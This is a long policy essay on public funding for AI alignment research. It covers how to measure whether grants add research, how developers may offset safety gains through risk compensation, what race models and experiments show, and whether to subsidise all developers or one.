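Tax relief can move research from one place to another without increasing it. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson studied research tax credits in American states from 1981 to 2004. When a state's credit made research 1% cheaper, research there eventually rose by about 2.5%, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. A British fund could similarly overstate its effect by counting an alignment researcher who moves from San Francisco to London as an addition to the field. Researchers who work mostly with laptops and rented computing power can move more easily than a chemistry laboratory can.

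Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* reviews a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, who searched decades of American budget decisions for changes in research funding that had little to do with the state of the economy. They found that a 1% rise in the government's stock of non-defence research raised business productivity by about 0.2%, but only after 8 to 15 years. The number of researchers and science doctorates also rose. Clancy cautions that Congress may increase funding just when a field is ripe for progress, as it did for space research after Sputnik, in which case the study would overstate the effect of the money. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little lasting productivity gain from defence research, even though Moretti and his co-authors found that it draws in private spending. An alignment fund could likewise persuade developers to spend more without making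 their systems safer.

Together, the studies support grants to people who are short of money, but give little reason to expect much from paying a rich developer for work it already wants done. None of them measured alignment research, so an alignment fund has good reason to collect its own evidence.

### Measuring additionality in an alignment fund

The fund has to begin its evaluation before it chooses any winners. Every applicant has a reason to claim that its research would not happen without the grant, so the fund should also ask what other funding each applicant has sought, who would do the work and what those people are doing now. Two years later, the fund can check what the unsuccessful applicants did. If most of them carried out their projects anyway, the winners probably would have too.

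Howell's comparison of applicants just above and just below the funding line would work here if the fund keeps its reviewers' scores. The Alignment Project turned down 41 of its shortlisted proposals, and AISI could follow them up now. But AISI's help with applicants' plans may have made it easier for rejected applicants to find money elsewhere. The comparison would then measure the value of the grant but not of AISI's advice.

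Drawing lots would give cleaner evidence. Suppose reviewers agree on the best 40 proposals but cannot rank the next 40. The fund could pay for the first 40 and draw 20 of the others at random. Apart from the funding, the 20 winners and 20 losers would then differ only by chance. With such small groups, though, chance can produce large differences. If about half of the losers carried out their projects anyway, the share among the winners would have to be some 30 percentage points higher before the fund could be fairly confident of an effect. With 100 in each group, 14 points would be enough. A fund should therefore use the same rules and questions in every round so that it can pool the results.

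The fund must track recipients' other income as well as their projects. If a philanthropic donor responds to a team's public grant by giving its own money to someone else, the team gains less than the full grant. Alignment research as a whole loses the donor's money only if it goes to another field, such as malaria research. If the donor instead funds an applicant the public fund rejected, comparing winners with rejected applicants shows a small effect, even if the public grant freed the donor's money for that applicant's alignment work. The fund can ask the few large donors what they would have funded, which is imperfect but better than guessing.

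Comparing funded and rejected applicants cannot show what happens inside the developers. If a public programme raises pay throughout the field, both groups face the higher pay. If a developer closes its own project because a university has taken up the problem, the closure doesn't appear in either group's figures. Before announcing a round, the fund should ask each developer for the number of full-time safety staff in each research area and its plans for the next two years. It should then collect the same figures every six months, along with where departing staff went. AISI could make this reporting a condition of partnership in the fund.

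Even good staff figures will not prove why a team shrank, because there are only a few frontier developers and they change plans for many reasons. The fund could learn more by staggering its topics. If it has eight equally promising research areas and money for four, it could randomly choose four to fund this year and fund the rest two years later. If developers' staff numbers then fell only in the funded areas, this would suggest that developers were leaving that work to the public programme. This design borrows the logic of the NIH study, with chance deciding which areas get money first, but eight areas are too few for a precise estimate.

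These estimates can be combined in one calculation, shown here with invented figures for the 20 grants awarded by lot. Each grant pays for three researchers, or 60 in total. After two years, the winning teams employ on average 1.5 more alignment researchers than the losing teams, or 30 more in total. The staggered topics and the departure records suggest that developers employ 10 fewer safety researchers because of the grants. The grants have therefore added 20 researchers to the field, which is one third of the 60 paid for, so the additionality is one third. Each added researcher has cost the government three times what the grants budgeted per researcher.

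## Predicting how developers respond when safety becomes cheaper

Even if a subsidy funds research that would not otherwise have happened, risk compensation can cancel the benefit and leave the world no safer. A government therefore needs to estimate how much of the safety gain will remain after developers respond.

The estimate starts from the gain expected if nobody changed their behaviour. Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety research, gives the example of a redesigned guardrail that engineers expect to cut a driver's chance of dying on impact by 10%. The offset share is the fraction of the expected gain that changes in behaviour cancel. In the earlier example, research could cut a 10% accident risk to 6%. If the risk falls only to 8%, the offset share is 50%, and if it doesn't fall at all, the share is 100%. If the risk rises to 11%, the share is 125% and the subsidy has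 backfired.

### One developer without competitors

The economist Philip Trammell, in *Notes on Risk Compensation*, reduces the problem to a single developer. People outside the company do an amount *S* of safety work. The developer sees the result and chooses *C*, which combines how capable its AI system is with how widely it deploys the system. The system then either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe is

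exp(−*C*/*S*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. A developer that builds nothing (*C* = 0) runs no risk. With *S* = 2 and *C* = 1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. Doubling *S* to 4 would raise it to 78% if the developer left *C* alone.

Trammell gives a catastrophe the value 0 and a safe outcome the value *C* + *k*, where *C* is capability and *k* is how much better building nothing is for the developer than a catastrophe. He measures capability by its value to the developer, so each extra unit of *C* adds one unit of value.

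The developer's expected payoff is the probability of safety times the value of a safe outcome, or exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*). A small increase in capability raises the value at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the probability at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. More capability pays as long as the first rate is higher. The developer stops where the two are equal, at *C* + *k* = *S*, and therefore chooses

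*C* = *S* − *k*

If *S* is no larger than *k*, it builds nothing. The table shows what happens when *S* is larger, with *k* set to 1 only for illustration.

| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen *C* | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance if *C* had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely here. When *S* rises from 2 to 4, the risk should fall from 39% to 22%, but it rises to 53%, an offset share of about 178%. The developer is acting in its own interest, because the value it gets from the extra capability outweighs the extra danger to it, raising its expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.9.

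The result depends on *k*, the value of what the developer already has. When *k* is zero, the developer has nothing to lose by building, and it always chooses *C* = *S*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 37% however much safety work outsiders do, so the offset share is exactly 100%. A positive *k* makes the developer more careful, since a catastrophe would also destroy what it already has, but this effect weakens as safety improves and the possible gains grow. With *k* = 1, what the developer already has is half the value of a safe outcome at *S* = 2 and only a tenth at *S* = 10.

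Safety work reduces the risk in this model only if *k* is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe. With *k* = −1, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 22% at *S* = 2 to 33% at *S* = 10. Trammell thinks a positive *k* is more common.

He compares safety work to better carrot farming. If a government makes carrots cheaper, people will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy fewer potatoes, more potatoes or the same number. In the model, doubling *S* lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same risk, so safety work makes capability less risky, much as better farming makes carrots cheaper. How much safety the developer then chooses depends on what it wants.

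Trammell gets a similar result when he replaces the exponential formula with a survival probability of 1 − *C*²/*S*, under which the first steps in capability add hardly any risk. With *k* = 0, the developer's choice again keeps survival constant, this time at two thirds. Under both formulas, safety work helps very capable systems, not only modest ones, and helps them enough to make the extra capability worth the danger.

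The order of events matters more. If the developer fixed its plans first and outsiders then added safety work, the risk would fall. Real developers respond after a delay. If the developer in the table took a year to move from *C* = 1 to *C* = 3, the world would have a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe during that year instead of 61%. Trammell also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, so the calculation excludes crowding out. A real developer could raise *C* and cut its own safety work at the same time.

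### When capability reaches a ceiling

Unlike any real company, the developer in Trammell's model can always get more value from more capability. The performance ceiling is the level beyond which more capability is currently impossible or too costly.

Suppose the ceiling is *C* = 3, with *k* still at 1. Up to *S* = 4 the ceiling makes no difference, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 47% as before. At *S* = 10 the developer would choose 9 but has to stop at 3, so the chance rises to 74% instead of falling to 41%. At *S* = 20 the chance is 86%. Once the developer is at the ceiling, it cannot turn added safety into more capability, so the offset share drops to zero.

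Safety work therefore first raises the risk and later lowers it. In Trammell's example, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer planes would crash. Early safety improvements made flying so common that accidents became more frequent. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight, because passengers gain little from a more reckless pilot beyond a slightly cheaper ticket.

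Danger keeps heroin use far below the level it would reach if the drug were safe. Trammell guesses that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests that a funder should find out how much further AI developers would go if they had no fear of an accident.

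A hard ceiling is a simplification. Trammell expects safety would still restrain a developer slightly even very close to its limit, so a little risk compensation would remain there.

### Adding a competitor

Competition can produce a full offset even if the value of AI does not grow. In an invented example, two developers compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, *C*₁ + *C*₂. A developer with *C* = 2 therefore wins two times in three against a rival with *C* = 1. If there is a disaster, both lose *d* and neither gets the prize. The chance of avoiding a disaster is exp(−(*C*₁ + *C*₂)/*S*).

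If the rival's capability is given, a little more capability wins a developer a larger share of the prize but makes a disaster more likely. In equilibrium, each chooses

*C* = *S*/(2 + 4*d*)

With *d* = 1 and *S* = 6, each developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 72%. If public research doubles *S* to 12, each doubles its capability to 2. Each still wins half the time, and the chance of avoiding disaster is still 72%. If they had stayed at 1, that chance would have risen to 85%.

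Both developers would be better off with hardly any capability, since they would still share the same prize at almost no risk. But each would then have a reason to move slightly ahead, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If a ceiling prevents either from going beyond 1, doubling *S* does raise the chance of avoiding disaster to 85%. That gain could be temporary, because the chance would return to 72% if new computer chips raised the ceiling to 2.

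Several assumptions combine to produce an offset of exactly 100%. Twice as much safety work permits exactly twice as much capability at the same risk. Only relative capability decides who wins. The prize and the cost of a disaster stay the same, and capability costs nothing except the added danger. Changing any of them can change the answer:

- If the prize doubles along with *S*, because safer and more capable systems are worth more, the developers choose 3 each and the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 61%. The offset share is above 100%.
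- If each unit of capability costs a developer 0.05, they choose about 0.79 at *S* = 6 and 1.33 at *S* = 12. The risk of disaster falls from 23% to 20%, compared with 12% if they had not reacted. The offset share is about 70%.

So even a small cost of capability preserves part of the safety gain. In the original example, raising the developers' own loss from a disaster, *d*, works much better than research. If *d* is 5 instead of 1, the chance of avoiding disaster is 91% for any value of *S*.

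### The safety-performance tradeoff model

Robert Trager and four co-authors studied this kind of competition with their safety-performance tradeoff model, which Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web app. The model starts from a curve that gives the highest performance available at each level of safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one such tradeoff, in which AI agents may work more slowly if they explain their reasoning in a form people can follow.

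A safety insight changes the tradeoff between performance and safety. In an invented example, a system with a performance of 10 is 90% safe, and one with a performance of 12 is 80% safe. After a breakthrough, they are 95% and 90% safe. A company at 10 can stay there and have a safer system, or move up to 12 and be exactly as safe as before. A company that fears losing to a rival will be tempted to move up. If 10 is the performance ceiling, the company has to stay there, and its system becomes safer.

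In the model, small safety insights can therefore leave total safety unchanged, because it starts to rise only once the cost of alignment has fallen far enough for the companies to reach the ceiling. A funder who measured the effect of the first few grants might conclude that alignment research doesn't work, even though a larger improvement would have raised safety.

The model also implies, oddly, that additional safety research may help most at companies that care little about safety. These companies are probably at the capability ceiling already, so any improvement in safety makes their systems safer. Companies that care somewhat about safety are holding back on capability, and a small improvement may persuade them to stop. Careless companies are still not preferable, since they start from a higher risk.

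Modeling Cooperation points out that a safety improvement can raise total risk in the model, but calls this highly unlikely in practice. It happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for who wins the competition. Trammell is more worried. He expects an offset above 100% to be typical when the developer has something to lose and is far below the ceiling, but he thinks one of these conditions often fails, so the offset is usually partial.

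The disagreement is partly about whether the stakes grow. Trammell's developer becomes less cautious because the value of success keeps growing while the value of what it already has stays the same. This doesn't happen when competitors fight over a fixed prize. In the two-developer example, the offset reaches at most 100% with a fixed prize but exceeds 100% as soon as the prize grows. People who expect more capable AI to be worth vastly more than today's AI therefore have more reason to fear that safety research will backfire.

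A safety insight could also raise the ceiling by encouraging researchers to develop new technologies, but the web app's version of the model leaves this out. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case too, though less than when companies are far below the ceiling.

### Reasons to expect a different response

The most common objection to this argument is that fear of accidents may not be what limits capability. If a developer is already building the most capable system that its computer chips and researchers allow, safer methods will not let it build a more capable one. One commenter on Trammell's post argued that "meaningful restraint" was absent from AI development and might never appear, in which case safety work would just reduce risk. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but he expected this to change if developers could build systems that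 promised enormous benefits and carried large risks.

A funder can look for evidence that a developer is holding back a release over safety concerns. If the developer has a finished system but won't release it until it can control the system better, a publicly funded solution may bring the release forward. The solution probably won't affect the release date if the developer is instead waiting for a data centre to be finished.

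*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which computing power limits progress. Three companies divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If 5% of computing power goes to safety, the probability of catastrophe along the way is 75%. If every company has to devote 25% to safety, the probability falls to 53.6%.

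Extra safety effort helps in this model, but with diminishing returns. By Gan's formula, five times as much computing power for safety builds safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. When the companies instead follow a common limit on capability research, chosen to serve their joint interests, the probability of catastrophe is 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and describes the numbers as illustrative, so they are not forecasts. The comparison does suggest that a safety programme can reduce risk and still leave most of the danger from racing.

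Developers may also misjudge the risk. Suppose Trammell's developer believes that safety work is twice as effective as it really is. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 4, it chooses *C* = 7 instead of 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 17% instead of 47%. With the same error at *S* = 10, the chance is 15%. The error makes catastrophe much more likely, but as before, more safety work slightly raises the risk.

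Misjudging how much safety has *improved* has a different effect. When *k* = 0, a developer that judges the improvement correctly always ends up with a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If *S* quadruples from 1 to 4 but the developer notices only a doubling, it doubles its capability and the chance rises to 61%. If *S* only doubles but the developer believes it has quadrupled, the chance falls to 14%. A subsidy is therefore more dangerous when researchers exaggerate their results. A funder reduces this danger by paying for independent checks of a new method and publishing its failures, even though the method stays the same.

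More resources may also lead a developer to take more safety measures. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* assumes that a developer has a safety budget, which is the most usefulness it will sacrifice to reduce risk. The developer spends this budget on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost.

In an invented example, a developer accepts a slowdown of at most 10%. Monitoring its system would slow it down by 8% and cut the risk of an accident from 12% to 8%. A second safeguard would slow it down by another 6%, so the developer does without it. If public research then halves the slowdown from monitoring to 4%, the developer can use both safeguards without exceeding its limit. If the second safeguard removes a quarter of the remaining risk, the risk falls to 6%. The public research has then reduced the risk even though the monitoring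 catches no more failures than before.

With monitoring at half the price, Trammell's developer would instead have considered using the freed 4% to go faster. The two models differ in what the developer holds roughly constant. A developer that always accepts about the same risk will cancel the safety gain, while one that always makes about the same sacrifice for safety will keep it. Asking developers how they set their safety budgets would give a funder some evidence of which description is closer, though developers may describe themselves too favorably.

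Redwood Research also argues that greater capability can itself increase a developer's safety budget. If each further gain in speed is worth less to a company than the last, a company that becomes more productive will give up more speed for safety. A developer with a year's lead can accept a two-month delay more easily than one with a three-month lead. Redwood Research thinks the effect is weaker than it first appears, because advances spread to competitors through products, new employees, conversation and hacking. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether additional computing power improves safety or performance faster.

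A developer may not weigh safety against usefulness systematically. Redwood Research notes that companies often adopt safeguards to satisfy regulators, employees or the public, who may have different ideas about which safeguards work. Such a company picks the measure that best calms its critics for the cost. A cheaper and better method could then go unused because no critic has heard of it. A funder would learn little from the offset share in that case, since the method never produced a safety gain to offset.

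### Evidence from drivers

No study has measured the offset share for frontier developers, and Trammell knew of no estimate for any field with risks to human survival. His one example from AI is a conjecture. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, makes AI more reliable, and he suggests that some companies may therefore be releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

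To measure the share, a fund would need a record of what developers planned before a new method appeared. It could ask each developer for the planned capability and release date of its next system, publish the method, and then compare the plans with what happened. The result would be rough, for the same reasons that staff figures are, but without such a record nobody could separate a reaction to the method from ordinary progress.

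The best-known evidence comes from driving. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely compensated for improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell acknowledges that many later studies, including some that followed up Peltzman's work, found little or no such compensation. Some critics infer that the effect is only a theoretical possibility.

Trammell thinks that goes too far. Drivers would obviously take more care if governments banned seat belts and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. He also argues that studies counting accidents soon after a safety measure can miss slower reactions. Drivers need time to notice that cars have become safer and to change their habits, and governments need time to raise speed limits. Still, an effect isn't necessarily large just because studies might miss it, and Trammell accepts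 that measured safety improvements usually help.

He considers the evidence for a large effect especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, citing Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010). Going slightly faster may win a racing driver the race but saves a commuter only a minute. If frontier developers compete more like racing drivers than commuters, studies of ordinary driving will understate their offset share. But a NASCAR driver can drive faster as soon as the car is safer, while a developer may need months and a new data centre to build a more capable system.

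### Evidence from race games

Laboratory games let researchers change the risk and watch what competitors do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 341 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. After the fifth round and each later one, the game had a 20% chance of ending. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were tied.

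Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of losing all their points, but the risk applied only if the player won or tied. It equalled a set maximum multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Lowering the maximum resembles a safety breakthrough because it makes the same behaviour less dangerous.

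Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and expected people to be more careful at 90%. They found almost no difference in how people behaved. On these figures, players would not have offset the benefit of a safer technology by acting less carefully. Players chose Unsafe roughly 56% of the time across the experiment. If both groups did so at that rate, a winner's risk would be about 50% at the higher maximum and 34% at the lower one.

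The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, and its choices differed by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, these players chose Unsafe less often, but the regressions and discussion indicate that they chose it more often, as risk compensation would predict. Even if every player in the group had always chosen Unsafe, a winner's risk could not have exceeded 10%, so the comparison could not have shown riskier choices fully offsetting the reduction in risk.

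Players responded more clearly to their opponents' choices. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were 80 to 90% higher in the two fullest analyses, which covered 2,888 decisions. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of those two analyses. All these findings came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned beforehand. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

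In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, with 60 player records for each model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans.

For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk. The last column below gives the fraction of the safety gain that changed behaviour would cancel when the maximum falls from 90% to 60%. It is an illustrative calculation from the reported shares, not one of their findings.

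| Model | Unsafe at 10% maximum | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% | Offset share, 90% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% | −25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% | 26% |

The three Gemini models took more risks as the game became safer, but not enough to cancel the gain. GPT-5.4 nano became more careful, which is why its figure is negative. Each percentage comes from only 20 players, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The table omits Claude Opus 5 because Pham and colleagues did not publish its shares by risk level, but that model behaved more like Trammell's developer. It almost never chose Unsafe at high risk and almost always chose it at low risk. Lowering the maximum from 90% to 10% would therefore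 raise a winner's risk of losing everything from about zero to about 10%.

These results are better evidence of how an offset share works than of how AI companies behave. When Pham and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those about how a move changed the state of the race. The models' choices also depended heavily on the instructions. Among the models tested for this, describing the company's executive as highly willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

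In Trammell's model, the response that matters most is that a developer with safer methods could decide to build a much more powerful system. The game also leaves this out, because an Unsafe choice moves a player only 1.5 steps however safe the technology becomes. Players also risk only their own points, so the game cannot show how people behave when most of the harm would fall on others.

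## Deciding who receives the support

A government could support every developer, a single developer, a public laboratory, or researchers at universities and non-profits. Supporting a developer can change who leads the race on capability as well as how safe its systems are, because developers use many of the same people and computers for both kinds of work and can shift support from one to the other. Supporting university researchers can also affect the race, since competing companies use their results.

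### How a subsidy enters the race

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager work out how a subsidy for computing power affects safety. In their model, each developer buys computing power, or compute, at a price *r* per unit. It uses an amount *X*ₚ to improve performance and an amount *X*ₛ to improve safety. A subsidy lowers the price, but the developer still decides how to use what it buys. Its performance is

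*p* = *B* × (*X*ₚ)^β

where ^ means "raised to the power". *B* is how productive the developer is at performance research, and β is how quickly performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, four times as much compute doubles performance.

Jensen and colleagues measure safety in odds. Odds of 9 mean nine chances of a safe outcome for every chance of a disaster, or 90%. The odds are

*s* = *A* × (*X*ₛ)^α × *p*^(−θ)

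*A* and α are the safety counterparts of *B* and β, which apply to performance. θ (theta) is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so it determines the safety tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds unless the developer does more safety work. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect the odds. θ can also be negative, if better systems are easier to make safe.

The contest works like the earlier one between two developers. Each developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1 is its share of the combined performance. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses *d*. All of them pay for their compute whatever happens.

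In one version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, so the world is safe only if all of them are. In the other, only the winner can. As an invented example, suppose one developer is 95% safe and has an 80% chance of winning, and its rival is 70% safe. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%, if either can cause one, and 90% if only the winner can. Now suppose a subsidy makes the leader 97% safe and raises its chance of winning to 95%, while the rival cuts corners to keep up and becomes 60% safe. The chance of avoiding disaster falls to 58% if the losing developer can still cause one, but rises to 95% if only the winner can.

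### Cheaper compute for every developer

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β, and raises it if θ is smaller. To see why, suppose a developer doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute. The extra safety work multiplies the odds by 2^α, but the extra performance multiplies them by 2^(−θβ). Together they multiply the odds by

2^(α − θβ)

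With α and β both at 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling all inputs multiplies the safety odds by 0.84, so a developer that was 90% safe becomes 88% safe. At θ = 0.5, doubling them multiplies the odds by 1.19, and the same developer goes from 90% to 91% safe.

These figures assume that developers keep dividing their compute in the same proportions, but in equilibrium they would adjust. If two identical developers with θ = 1.5 and *d* = 0.5 are each 90% safe, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 81%. Halving the price of compute nearly doubles the amount they buy, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls only to about 80%, because they shift some of their compute towards safety. Cutting the price by 90% would lower that chance to about 77%. With these invented values, a general compute subsidy does little harm, but it is expensive and does not improve safety.

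θ has no established value for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, but harmlessness in a chatbot is very different from the reliability of a system that can act on its own for days. If human supervisors find more capable systems harder to check, θ could be high.

A government could avoid some of this problem by paying only for compute that goes to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a laboratory should take extra safety compute from its customers or from capability research. In his baseline, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Among the rules he tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This suggests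 that a developer could do much more safety work without slowing its capability research, if somebody compensated it for the lost sales. But the model has only one laboratory, and a real developer that turned customers away might lose them to a rival.

### Why the number of developers matters

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a different condition for when extra resources help. They study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first but leaves less for safety.

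An earlier version in *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) describes the race in more detail. Chance partly determines when each firm finishes. The risk of catastrophe depends on how much the first firm to finish spent on speed relative to safety. If a catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss; otherwise, the winner takes a prize.

Adding firms to this race weakens each firm's reason to hurry, because each has less influence over who wins. But a firm bears the consequences of its own recklessness only if it wins, and more rivals make that less likely. The second effect outweighs the first, so splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes a catastrophe more likely when it arrives.

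Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms. With fewer firms than this, each expects to gain from the arrival of AGI, but with more, they race even though they expect to lose from it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more.

A simplified version with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose each of *n* firms has *R* units of resources and spends a share *z* on speed. The chance that its AI causes a catastrophe is also *z*, so a firm that spends 30% of its resources on speed builds an AI with a 30% risk. A safe winner gets 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm 0.5. Each unit spent on speed gives a firm roughly a 10% chance of finishing per year, and a payoff loses about 10% of its value with each year of delay.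 In equilibrium,

(1 − 3*z*) + *Rz*[(*n* − 1) − (2.5*n* − 1)*z*] = 0

| Firms | Risk with 1 unit each | Risk with 10 units each | Risk if they share 8 units | Average wait for AGI if they share 8 units | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives, sharing 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.9% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 4.4 years | +0.22 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.8 years | 0 |
| 8 | 35.8% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 3.5 years | −0.10 |

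The effect of extra resources depends on whether there are more or fewer than four firms. When firms have very few resources, AGI is far off, and each firm mostly balances reaching it sooner against reaching it safely. They then spend about a third of their resources on speed. When firms have plenty, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one of them does, so they care mostly about who wins. Two firms would then spend only about a quarter on speed, but eight would spend about 37%. Four firms would spend about a third in either case, so extra resources don't change the risk.

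With eight firms, each expects to lose 0.10 when AGI arrives. A firm that dropped out would expect to lose 0.18, because it could no longer win but a rival's catastrophe would still hit it. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, suggests this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while racing to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses methods for valuing investments under uncertainty and finds a similar "suicide region", in which competitive pressure makes firms invest as fast as possible despite an expected loss.

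The critical number depends heavily on how much each firm would lose in a catastrophe. In the simplified version, it falls from four to three if that loss is 1 instead of 0.5, and rises to six if the loss is 0.25. A government therefore can't tell whether a subsidy is safe just by counting the frontier developers.

Models also differ on whether more firms mean more risk. An earlier solo paper, Polborn (2025), found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes the players less reckless. In that model, every player ends up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, described earlier, adding competitors can either raise or lower the risk.

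The two main models describe different effects of a subsidy for all developers, so the conditions they place on its effect can both hold. For Jensen and colleagues, the effect depends on θ, and for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it depends on the number of firms. In the earlier version by Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, risk depends only on the ratio of speed to safety, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. That is the same as setting θ equal to α/β, the one case where Jensen and colleagues find that the price of compute has no effect on safety. The subsidy then matters only because it brings AGI sooner, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* leaves timing out. Support for every developer therefore looks most promising when there are few of them and safety scales well with compute, and most dangerous when there are many and safety scales badly.

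### Backing one developer

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% as a subsidy brings one developer's price of compute close to zero, as long as the developers lose something in a disaster. The subsidised developer's rivals can then hardly compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety.

Unless θ is low, subsidizing the same developer's compute lowers safety at first, and safety recovers only once the subsidy is large. A government that planned a large subsidy but ran out of money halfway could leave the world less safe than if it had offered no subsidy.

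Even the result for a large subsidy depends on a prize of fixed size. Jensen and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly hold if developers also value performance for its own sake, for example because they want advanced AI sooner. In Trammell's model, a lone developer still turns extra safety into capability because the capability is worth more to it. A developer without competitors has one less reason to take risks, but may still have others.

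Having a single developer seems to help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would wipe out both firms' profits, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Even if each firm sees at once when the other stops, they always take the technology at least as far as a single firm without a competitor would. If they learn of a stop only after a delay, they may go further, and with a long enough delay they may never stop. So a single developer would stop no later, and perhaps earlier, but it would still ignore the harm to outsiders.

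A government that can afford only a moderate subsidy has to decide which developer to favour. Suppose one developer is more productive at performance research. If every developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the less productive one when θ is low and the more productive one when θ is high enough. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the more productive one whenever θ is above −1. This range includes every case where performance makes safety harder and some where it makes safety easier.

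A subsidy to one developer also changes how the other behaves. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, and helping the leader widens its lead and pushes the laggard to cut corners on safety. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and a bigger lead eases the pressure on the leader. In one example from Jensen and colleagues, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidy halves the recipient's price of compute. Subsidising the more productive developer is the best policy when θ is moderately high, but at the highest values it is best to subsidise neither.

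A government might prefer to help the more cautious developer. Jensen and colleagues examine this with two developers that are equally good at safety research, one of which knows how hard safety is while the other underestimates it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the realistic developer is better when the other is wildly overconfident, but helping the overconfident one can be safer when it is only somewhat overconfident. If every developer can cause a disaster, helping the realistic one isn't reliably better even when the disagreement is large.

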